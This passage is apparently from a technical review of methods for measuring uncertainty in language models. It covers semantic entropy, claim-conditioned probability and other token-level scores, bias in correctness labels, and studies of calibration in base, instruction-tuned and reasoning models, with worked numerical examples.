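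Models from different companies have different styles, so differences in form can affect these comparisons too, and an operator that confuses style with content would make them worse. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, mathematics with written reasoning, and questions about scientific papers, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to the variety of valid answers. In one test, models could decline the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty. On HotpotQA, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with the within term. On TruthfulQA, it was 73.0% with total uncertainty and 75.0% with the within term.

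### How correctness labels can favor a wording

Researchers must label each answer right or wrong to calculate an AUROC, and these labels can mix up form and content, as the operators can. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its Rouge-L score was above 0.3. This score finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with a reference answer, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that the sequence makes up.

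If the reference answer is "Canberra", the response "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its F1 score is 0.29, so the rule marks a right answer wrong for being too long. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and counts as right. When labels penalize length, an uncertainty score that rises with length will seem to predict errors.

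These cases were uncommon in the original experiments, where answers were short. Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 answers from each dataset by hand and agreed with 96% of the automatic labels for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. When they instead required an exact match with the reference, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51% to 39%, but semantic entropy kept most of its lead over plain entropy. On CoQA, where wording varies more, that lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.002 and both AUROCs fell by almost a tenth. Random labeling errors would pull all scores toward 0.5, which may explain much of the change on CoQA. But exact matching also marks answers wrong for unusual wording, and plain entropy is sensitive to wording too.

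Word overlap fails badly as a test of whether full-sentence answers are correct, so Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, and checked its judgments against people's. Most later studies also use a model as the judge. Hamidieh and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Santilli and colleagues that found model judging to be the most reliable existing method.

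However, the judge and the operator then perform almost the same task, checking whether two texts give the same answer. If both are lenient toward long answers, or both treat a year and a full date as different, their mistakes will coincide and the uncertainty score will look better than it is. If only one of them treats two answers as different, the score will look worse, as in the television service example.

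This matters most for the trained operator, because it learned which answers belong together from a judge's verdicts. Hoche and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B to label the training data and Llama 3.1 70B to label the test data. Using two judges prevents the operator from learning biases specific to one model, but not biases that both models share. They also repeated the evaluation with a label based on whether most of the 20 sampled answers were right, instead of whether the model's most likely answer was. The gain for semantic entropy rose from 0.116 to 0.135, so the improvement doesn't depend on which label is used. Both labels still came from a model judge. Testing whether the judge favors a certain length would require people to grade short and long answers and compare the judge's error rates on the two groups.

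## Benchmarks of methods that separate wording from claims in one output

Sampled biographies of the same person often mention different facts, which makes them hard to group by meaning. Sampling can still show that a long answer is unreliable overall. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) is a large comparison of uncertainty methods. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the best sampling method had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.64, compared with 0.26 for the output's raw probability. But readers can't tell from one score for a whole biography which claim to check.

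Farquhar and colleagues' test on biographies scored each claim, but it needed 18 extra answers per claim. Using the probabilities that the model computed while it wrote the text takes less computation. Liang and colleagues note that the whole sequence is too coarse a unit for scoring claims and that a single token is too small to carry a meaning. Methods of this kind therefore score individual words or tokens and combine the scores for each claim.

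### Three decisions in one word

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that affect a word's probability. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and is about to add "painting". The probability of "painting" depends on whether the model gives a subject or a year (claim type uncertainty), whether it prefers "painting" to a word such as "art" (surface form uncertainty), and whether it favors painting over acting (claim uncertainty). Only claim uncertainty bears on factual error, because mentioning the subject before the year or using a synonym doesn't make a biography less accurate.

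Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), estimates the probability of the word's meaning, given the earlier text and the type of claim:

CCP = P(meaning | type, earlier text) = P(meaning and type | earlier text) / P(type | earlier text)

If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. Both probabilities are sums over words, so the remaining task is to decide which words go into each sum. The method takes the ten most probable words at that position, puts each in place of the chosen word, and has an entailment classifier compare the new text with the original. A word that entails the original has the same meaning and goes into both sums. A word that contradicts it makes a different claim of the same type, so it goes only into the denominator. The method treats a neutral word as the start of another type of claim and drops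 it:

CCP = Σ P(entailing words) / Σ P(entailing or contradicting words)

Here is an invented distribution for the word after "She graduated in". The labels are stipulated and don't come from a classifier.

| Word | Probability | Label | In the numerator | In the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting (chosen) | 0.35 | entails | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| art | 0.15 | entails | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| acting | 0.20 | contradicts | – | 0.20 |
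| sculpture | 0.10 | contradicts | – | 0.10 |
| 1998 | 0.20 | neutral | – | – |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The CCP is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, while the raw probability of "painting" is 0.35. The raw probability is the product of three factors, one for each decision:

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.625 × 0.70

The model names a subject with probability 0.80. If it names a subject, it means painting with probability 0.625, and if it means painting, it writes "painting" instead of "art" with probability 0.70. CCP keeps only the second factor, 0.625. This factorization applies the division into meaning and wording from the theory of string entropy to a single word, with an extra factor, 0.80, for the choice of claim.

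The result depends heavily on the classifier's labels. Graduating in art doesn't imply graduating in painting, so a strict classifier would call "art" neutral, and the CCP would fall to 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. Someone can also graduate in both painting and acting, so a classifier might call "acting" and "sculpture" neutral. If it still accepted "art", the CCP would be 1, and the score would not reflect the model's doubt about the subject.

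To score a claim, the method multiplies the CCPs of its words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1. If the only other content word in the claim about painting had a CCP of 0.9, the uncertainty would be 1 − 0.625 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

### The biography benchmark

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies that seven models wrote, covering 100 people in each of four languages. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and matched each claim to the words that expressed it. This matching failed for about 5% of Vicuna 13B's claims, which the researchers excluded. For English, they took the correctness labels from FactScore, a program that uses ChatGPT to check claims against Wikipedia. People labeled the claims in the other languages.

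The table gives the AUROC with which each score predicted unsupported claims. Raw probability is the product of the probabilities of the claim's words, and P(True) comes from asking the model whether its own claim is true.

| Model and language | CCP | Raw probability | Token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
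| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP has the highest score in every row, but its leads for GPT-4 and for Yi over P(True) are well within the margin of error. Its absolute scores are also modest. For GPT-4, where 7.5% of the claims were false, CCP was only slightly better than guessing.

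Two people also checked 100 English claims by Vicuna 13B. Against their verdicts, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore and 0.69 for token entropy, the best of the other uncertainty scores. CCP thus did as well as FactScore without access to Wikipedia, which FactScore consults. However, CCP's lead of 0.06 could easily be chance, since only about 30 of the claims were false. AUROC also favors scores that rank claims finely, which puts FactScore at a disadvantage because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

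Individual scores could be badly wrong. CCP gave the maximum uncertainty, 1.0, to a true claim that Werner Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, but a lower uncertainty, 0.82, to the false claim that Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958 (she died on October 2).

FactScore's labels matched the human verdicts on only 77% of the 100 claims, so labeling errors probably lowered the English results. Vashurin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later repeated the benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's labels matched human ones on 98% of a sample of English claims and 89% in each of the other languages. CCP's AUROC for Mistral 7B was now 0.74, compared with 0.65 for raw probability. Across five combinations of model and language, CCP ranged from 0.61 to 0.74, and the only method to match it was P(True), on the Chinese biographies.

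### Shorter answers and running time

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter texts and a different definition of a claim. It contains answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The answers averaged about 25 tokens. A simple program split them into claims at function words and punctuation, in 0.2% of the time the models took to write them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labeled each claim as correct or incorrect. The benchmark keeps only the answers on which the two agreed completely, which are 4,873 of the original 6,448 and contain 20,751 claims.

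| Method | AUROC | Extra time, relative to writing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.3% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.3% |

CCP's lead over the chosen token's probability is 0.04, less than half its lead over raw probability in the repeated test on Mistral's biographies. The lead is probably smaller because a question such as "Who was the first Carolingian king?" already determines which claim comes next, so there is less irrelevant uncertainty to remove. Even the best method caught only 48% of the false claims at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones.

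The running time is unexpectedly high, because Fadeeva and colleagues had reported that CCP added only 3% to 8%. They didn't count the time for splitting and matching claims, but this can't explain the difference, since splitting took almost no time in the later benchmark. The texts, hardware and software all differed. CCP also runs its classifier on up to ten alternatives at each position, so its running time depends on how efficiently the software batches those comparisons.

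### Replacing the classifier

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entailment classifier with counts from Wikipedia. In its example, an answer gives a price of $1,699. The model may split its probability between "699" and "499" after "$1,", which is uncertainty about the price, or between "an" and "the" after "$1,699 with", which is only uncertainty about wording.

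The method distinguishes these cases by looking up each token's most frequent neighbors in Wikipedia. Tokens that share many neighbors, such as "699" and "499", can replace each other in a text, so the method treats them as contradictory. It treats tokens as compatible if they have different neighbors or if one is the beginning of the other. It then builds a matrix from these relations and the tokens' probabilities, and calculates the matrix's von Neumann entropy, as kernel language entropy does for whole answers.

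Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs of synonyms and found that they scored as substantially more compatible than other related words. This matters because synonyms might also be expected to share neighbors, which would lead the method to mistake a choice of wording for a contradiction. The result makes the shortcut plausible for typical cases, although it still scores tokens without taking the sentence into account.

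The researchers tested the new method on 698 answers from 16 models, which contained 9,359 claims. CCP had the best AUROC by a small margin, but the new method did better on the claims it ranked as most doubtful. With thresholds that caught up to 20% of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP. The new method added 5.6% to the running time, while versions of CCP with a similar AUROC added 46% even on a graphics processor. The researchers chose the new method's best settings using the same 698 answers, which favors it somewhat, but it kept its balance of speed and accuracy on 4,673 other answers.

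*Semantic token clustering* uses no outside data. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters using the model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. One cluster contains "TV", "television" and "televis", and another contains "plane" and "aircraft". The clustering takes at most 34 minutes and is done once per model. For each token in an answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster and of any other token that begins the text that follows, such as "tele" in "television". The uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these sums.

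If "painting" and "art" were in the same cluster, the word in the earlier example would score 0.50. Like CCP, the method merges wordings, but it keeps "1998", so the score still includes uncertainty about which claim to make. This makes little difference for short answers, the only kind Cao and colleagues tested. These AUROCs are averages over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
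|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |
| CCP | 0.788 | 0.883 | 0.735 |
| Semantic entropy, six answers | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| Raw probability | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| Relevance-weighted tokens | 0.701 | 0.856 | 0.663 |

Merging wordings improved on raw probability by 0.02 to 0.04. On Natural Questions, it added 0.5% to 2.6% to the running time, while CCP added 62% to 133%. The clusters ignore context, however, so a word with two meanings has to go into one cluster. Similar embeddings also don't guarantee the same meaning, so Cao and colleagues left numerals out of the clustering. Merging two similar numbers could hide an error like the one in the "$1,699" example.

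### Weighting tokens by relevance

The relevance-weighted method in the last row of the table is the token-level part of SAR, which Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. It deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. Tokens whose removal changes the meaning more get a larger weight:

uncertainty = Σ weight × (−log P(token))

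This method weights each token by its relevance, and the weights sum to one. In the answer "density of an object", the word "of" can have a very low probability that has nothing to do with physics, and the method gives it little weight. When OPT 13B answered questions about supplied passages, most tokens had low relevance, but together they contributed most of the uncertainty.

Weighting tokens by relevance barely improves on plain entropy. Averaged over four chat models and two datasets, relevance weighting had an AUROC of 0.678, while plain entropy had 0.675. A companion score that compares whole sampled answers reached 0.727, so nearly all of SAR's advantage came from sampling. Vashurin and colleagues similarly found that relevance weighting was within 0.01 of perplexity, which weights all tokens equally, for every range of output lengths. When Hoche and colleagues added their better measure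 of meaning to a token-weighting method, it also improved less than the methods that compare answers.

The example of the graduate suggests why. "Painting" is the most relevant word in the claim, so it gets a large weight, and its negative log-probability is −log 0.35 whether the rest of the probability is on "art" or on "acting". Relevance measures how much a word contributes to the sentence, but separating wording from content requires information about what the model might have written instead.

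### Using only the most probable answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, make no attempt to compare meanings. Their method generates ten answers, keeps the *K* most probable, and calculates a lower limit on the entropy over strings. No other answer can be more probable than the last one kept, which has probability p_K, so each of the others has a surprise of at least −log p_K. Using this minimum for all the remaining probability gives

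H ≥ −log p_K − Σ p_i log(p_i / p_K)

Here *K* counts whole answers, whereas CCP's ten alternatives are words. For the question about France, if "Paris" has probability 0.5 and a second answer has 0.4, the limit is 0.80 and the full entropy is 0.94. The limit is the same whether the second answer is "Rome" or "It's Paris".

This score nevertheless had an average AUROC of 0.739 over five models and three datasets, compared with 0.715 for the log probability of the single best answer and 0.618 for semantic entropy. Its lead over the log probability is partly due to tuning. Nguyen and colleagues keep only answers whose probability exceeds a threshold, which they chose separately for each model and dataset using 100 questions with known answers. The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

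The low result for semantic entropy is weak evidence against grouping answers by meaning, because the experiment generated answers with a form of beam search, while Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy for random samples. The experiment also judged correctness by word overlap, which can penalize a correct answer for being long. The result does support the claim that string probabilities already contain most of the useful signal for short answers, where wording varies little.

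### Entailment between fragments

CCP uses a classifier trained on complete sentences to compare fragments that stop at the word in question, such as "She graduated in painting" and "She graduated in 1998". For Vicuna 13B, the AUROC was 0.66 when the classifier was given the earlier words of the claim, 0.64 when it was given only the two words, and 0.59 when it was given the whole sentence up to that point. With so much shared text, the classifier too often labeled the two versions as having the same meaning. Duan and colleagues found a related weakness in longer answers. When they checked answers averaging more than 20 tokens by hand, about 37% of the entailment judgments were undesirable.

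The short claims in *MUCH* often made no sense alone, so Dentan and colleagues gave the classifier eight tokens of context on either side of each claim. Performance was better in English than in the other languages, which they attribute to the classifier's training.

It is unclear how much a better classifier would help. In the biography test, a classifier with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million, but in the later comparison with the Wikipedia method, CCP reached its best results only with a strong classifier. Larger classifiers may make the same errors on fragments as smaller ones.

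### Facts decided before the scored word

A word's probability depends on everything the model has already written, so uncertainty about a fact can be resolved before the fact appears. Suppose a model is evenly split between "She trained as a painter" and "She trained as an actor". It has to choose between "a" and "an" first. Once it has written "an", "actor" is nearly certain and gets a CCP close to 1. The uncertainty was in the choice of "an", but CCP gives every function word a value of 1, so the claim gets almost no uncertainty. The standard list of function words even includes "not". Skipping these words is still worthwhile on average, since it raised the AUROC for Vicuna from 0.63 to 0.66.

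The same thing happens across sentences. If a model splits its probability between 1879 and 1889 for a physicist's year of birth and wrongly writes 1889, it may later add with high confidence that the physicist was 32 in 1921. CCP can flag the wrong year, but the wrong age appears reliable because it follows from that year.

To correct for this, *IUQ* (2026) makes a claim's score depend on the claims before it. It starts with the share of sampled replies that support the claim, then adjusts that share for signs that earlier claims in the reply were unfaithful. The influence of earlier claims decays exponentially from claim to claim. This should help with the age, though it again requires sampling several replies. It would help less with "actor", where the decision falls within a single claim.

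### Alternatives outside the top ten

CCP uses only the ten most probable words at each position, and some services provide fewer. OpenAI provided only five for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which may have contributed to the low scores for those models. In a test on Vicuna, reducing the number from ten to five lowered the AUROC by 0.02, while increasing it beyond eight brought no gain.

Leaving out the words beyond the top ten does little harm when the probability is spread evenly. If a model gives 40 possible years a probability of 0.025 each, the CCP of the chosen year is 0.1 instead of 0.025, and either value is low enough to flag the claim. The omission does more harm when the top ten words all mean the same thing. If their total probability is 0.60 and the other 0.40 is scattered over many rarer words that contradict them, the CCP is 1 instead of the correct 0.60.

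The probability outside the top ten limits the size of this error. If *N* is the numerator, *D* the denominator and *R* the unseen probability, and the classifier's labels are right, the true value must be between

N / (D + R) and (N + R) / (D + R)

In the example with the scattered words, these limits are 0.60 and 1. For "She graduated in painting", where the five words account for all the probability, *R* is zero and both limits equal 0.625. Software can calculate *R* with negligible extra computation, and a large value is a reason to examine more alternatives before trusting a high CCP.

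## Calibration studies: when grouped probabilities can be trusted

Even a method that removed every effect of wording would only show how a model divides its probability among answers, not how often those answers are right. If all the ways of writing "Paris" have a grouped probability of 0.9, answers with that score may be right 90% of the time, or only 60%. Researchers check this by comparing grouped probabilities with the correct answers over thousands of questions.

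### Calibration over classes

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the ordinary definition of calibration to meaning classes. They use a collapsing function *B*, which takes a prompt *x* and a reply *z* and returns a class. The grouped probability of class *k* is

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all replies *z* for which B(x, z) = k

The class with the highest grouped probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The model is calibrated with respect to *B* if, for every level of confidence *c*,

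P(the top class is correct | confidence = c) = c

The definition works for any grouping, and a model can be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

The definition also covers only the top class. A calibrated 0.6 for Paris doesn't guarantee that the other 0.4 is divided correctly between Lyon and Rome. Calibration of every class at once is a much stronger property, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to have it.

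### From pretraining to calibration

A base model learns by reducing its loss, the negative log probability it assigned to the text that came next. The loss is computed only from the probabilities of tokens, so it isn't obvious why reducing it should make probabilities over meanings accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step argument for why it should, but fully prove only the first step.

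The proved step connects calibration to the loss. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top class a probability of 0.7, but the class is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in that class by 0.64 and rescaling lowers the class to 0.6. The wordings within the class keep their relative probabilities, so the loss changes only because the class's probability has changed. The average loss per question falls by

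0.6 log(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.023

The theorem concerns adjustments that raise or lower the top class's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. It states that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers the loss, it will already have learned it during pretraining. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version of this assumption. The assumption is plausible because it requires only that simple changes no longer help, not that the model is the best possible one.

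The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can lower the probability of a Paris answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. In the example, the adjustment is

new p(token) ∝ old p(token) × (1 − 0.36 g)

where *g* is the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. Suppose the reply could begin with "Paris" (*g* = 1), "Lyon" (*g* = 0) or "It's" (*g* = 0.7). After rescaling, "Paris" becomes 14% less probable and "Lyon" 33% more probable. "It's" stays the same, because a reply that begins with it is no more likely than the average reply to name Paris.

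Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this calculation if it has access to *g*. They conjecture that a model that can estimate *g* will also learn during training to make the adjustment. If so, a base model should be calibrated whenever it can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be divided among the classes, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

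This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Instruction tuning that rewards good replies can break calibration, because the training no longer minimizes the loss in the theorem. Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples and called for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for the mathematics questions, written reasoning. They drew 50 replies to each question and grouped them with simple text rules for most of the mathematics and a Qwen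 model for the rest.

The table gives the calibration error of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of expected calibration error. A value of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
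| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models' calibration errors were at most 0.031 when they answered directly. The errors were about the same for full sentences as for single words, even though sentences can be worded in many more ways, which suggests that the grouping removed most of the form uncertainty. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly. Calibration was unrelated to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated.

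The calibration errors near 0.95 for the tuned models' short answers are suspicious, because they require a model to be almost always certain and almost always wrong. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when told to answer in one word. The researchers excluded replies that were too long, so the remaining replies may not have been typical. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are better evidence of overconfidence.

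A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training harms calibration more than imitation does. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies), was much worse. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same loss as pretraining and preference training does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that "instruction-tuned" is too broad a category for predicting calibration.

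The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's answers would be divided among the classes. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Most cases where both prediction and calibration were poor involved written reasoning, so the 15 results don't rule out some other effect of reasoning.

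The theory applies only to questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where the answer people usually write is often wrong. A more practical limitation is that most people use tuned models, whose calibration is least reliable.

### What reasoning does to the answer token

Because an answer token's probability is conditional on the reasoning before it, the overall probability of an answer *a* is an average over every piece of reasoning *r* that the model could write:

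P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

A single run gives only P(a | x, r) for the reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to 42 in six runs out of ten and to 36 in the other four, and in each run the model assigns 0.99 to the number it reached and 0.01 to the other. The grouped probability of 42 is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, compared with the 0.99 seen in a single run that reached 42.

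The formula for the effect of option order can also separate these sources of uncertainty:

H(answer) = average H(answer given the reasoning) + I(answer; reasoning)

In the example, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.08 bits remain after the reasoning and 0.89 bits come from differences between runs. The final token's probability reflects only the 0.08 bits.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. They used two scores, the probability of the answer's tokens and agreement, which is the share of ten runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio, where higher is better.

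| Dataset | Score | Direct | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
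| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds) | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, training to reason raised accuracy from 64% to 80%, but the answer's probability became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Agreement between runs became much more useful. On the pet images, however, agreement lost at least half its value, although Welch and colleagues describe it as reliable across all the datasets. Identifying a breed requires little reasoning, so the extra text may have made the runs similar without making them more accurate.

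To test why the answer's probability fails, they took 3,900 OK-VQA replies in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recalculated the answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy can't explain the change. Much of the high probability apparently came from the model repeating a conclusion already in the text. The result was less clear on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking considerably worse, possibly because it removed necessary steps of the calculation.

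Vision may make the problem worse, since a model can reason confidently from a detail it has misread, but a similar pattern appears in text. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked Qwen 2.5's uncertainty on GSM8K problems and found that it fell in much the same way during correct and incorrect reasoning. The two differed in some sections, however, and the pattern over the whole text strongly predicted correctness. The steps before an answer can therefore contain information that the last token lacks.

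Repeated runs avoid the problem with the last token, but the share of runs that agree on an answer can still be miscalibrated. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident when they reasoned about GSM8K problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only a modest share of runs gave it. Suppose 60% of runs reach the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones. The most common answer in 50 runs will almost certainly be right, although its confidence is only 0.6. That figure is still useful as the chance that a single run will be right.

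*CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction between confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and confidence afterwards, which estimates whether the particular answer it reached is correct. The method asks the model to state both and trains each on its own target, which improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. In the example, 0.6 is a good estimate before reasoning, but the finished reasoning may justify a higher or lower figure.

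### Printed confidence

A printed confidence is a number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. It isn't split among different wordings of the answer, but it is itself text the model has learned to write.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's reported confidence measures. A model answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The model gave its rating before it was told about this choice. The test used Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, all without reasoning, on questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

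Token probabilities predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 when models rated their confidence on a ten-label scale and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave it as a number. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of the questions, so its rating could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Printed confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The difference in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 for the ten labels. For token probabilities, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually close to zero.

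That gap alone doesn't prove that the printed confidence rating measures something other than correctness. If a model declined to answer whenever its rating was below 70, the rating would perfectly predict whether it answered, regardless of how well it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered but was close to chance at predicting correctness, which is stronger evidence that the rating partly measures readiness to commit to an answer.

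The gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models. Findings differ on whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so as they reasoned more deeply, especially on tasks where deeper reasoning didn't raise accuracy. Welch and colleagues cite earlier work on text models in which slow, deliberate reasoning improved the calibration of self-reported confidence.

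### Calibrating against a reference

If grouped probabilities are systematically too high or too low, researchers can try to correct them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an invented medical example. Under one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under another prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their combined probability is 0.60 under both prompts.

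However, 0.60 is the probability that the model will write a phrase that means urgent, which may differ from the patient's chance of needing urgent care. Dixon calls the patient's chance a posterior, the probability of a state given the evidence. To estimate it, someone must first assign each phrase to the state it expresses, or to a separate category if it expresses none. This assignment is the semantic map. Suppose the phrase probabilities total 0.60 for urgent, 0.25 for routine, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for other phrases. Leaving out the other phrases and rescaling gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

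A calibration function then converts these numbers into an estimate of the posterior. Dixon fits the function on cases where the posterior is known, using the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities. In the example, the result might be 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01. The grouped probability of urgent was more than twice that of routine, but the two calibrated probabilities are almost equal. A patient with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have the same most likely state but a much clearer case for urgent care.

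Rescaling can magnify mistakes. Dixon proves that if the listed states have a total probability of at least *m*, and the combined error from misassigned phrases and inaccurate probabilities is *e* (less than *m*), then

sum of absolute errors in the rescaled probabilities ≤ 2e / m

With *e* = 0.03, the limit rises from 0.075 to 0.30 as *m* falls from 0.80 to 0.20. This is another reason to report the mass on answer choices before rescaling.

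Dixon compared grouped phrase probabilities with printed ones on 200 short market commentaries, which the model had to classify as favorable to shares, mixed, unfavorable or unclear. The phrase probabilities gave the expected classification for 88.5% of the commentaries and the printed probabilities for 81.5%, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). The expected classifications came from a manual check against fixed definitions, so the test measured how well the model read the evidence, not whether it could predict the market.

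In a controlled experiment on simulated cases with exact posteriors over three states, Dixon fitted the calibration function on 240 cases and tested it on 100 others, for GPT-4.1-mini and an older small OpenAI model. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 0.04 for both models. The method also produced ranges intended to contain the true posterior 90% of the time. They contained it in 94 of the 100 test cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 90 for the older model.

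Calibration was essential to this result. The models could answer only with three short codes, so their wording could barely vary. Even so, the entropy of their raw probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the entropy of the true posterior. Calibration raised the correlation to 0.74. A model's probabilities can therefore contain almost no uncertainty about wording or format and still poorly reflect how uncertain the answer is given the evidence.

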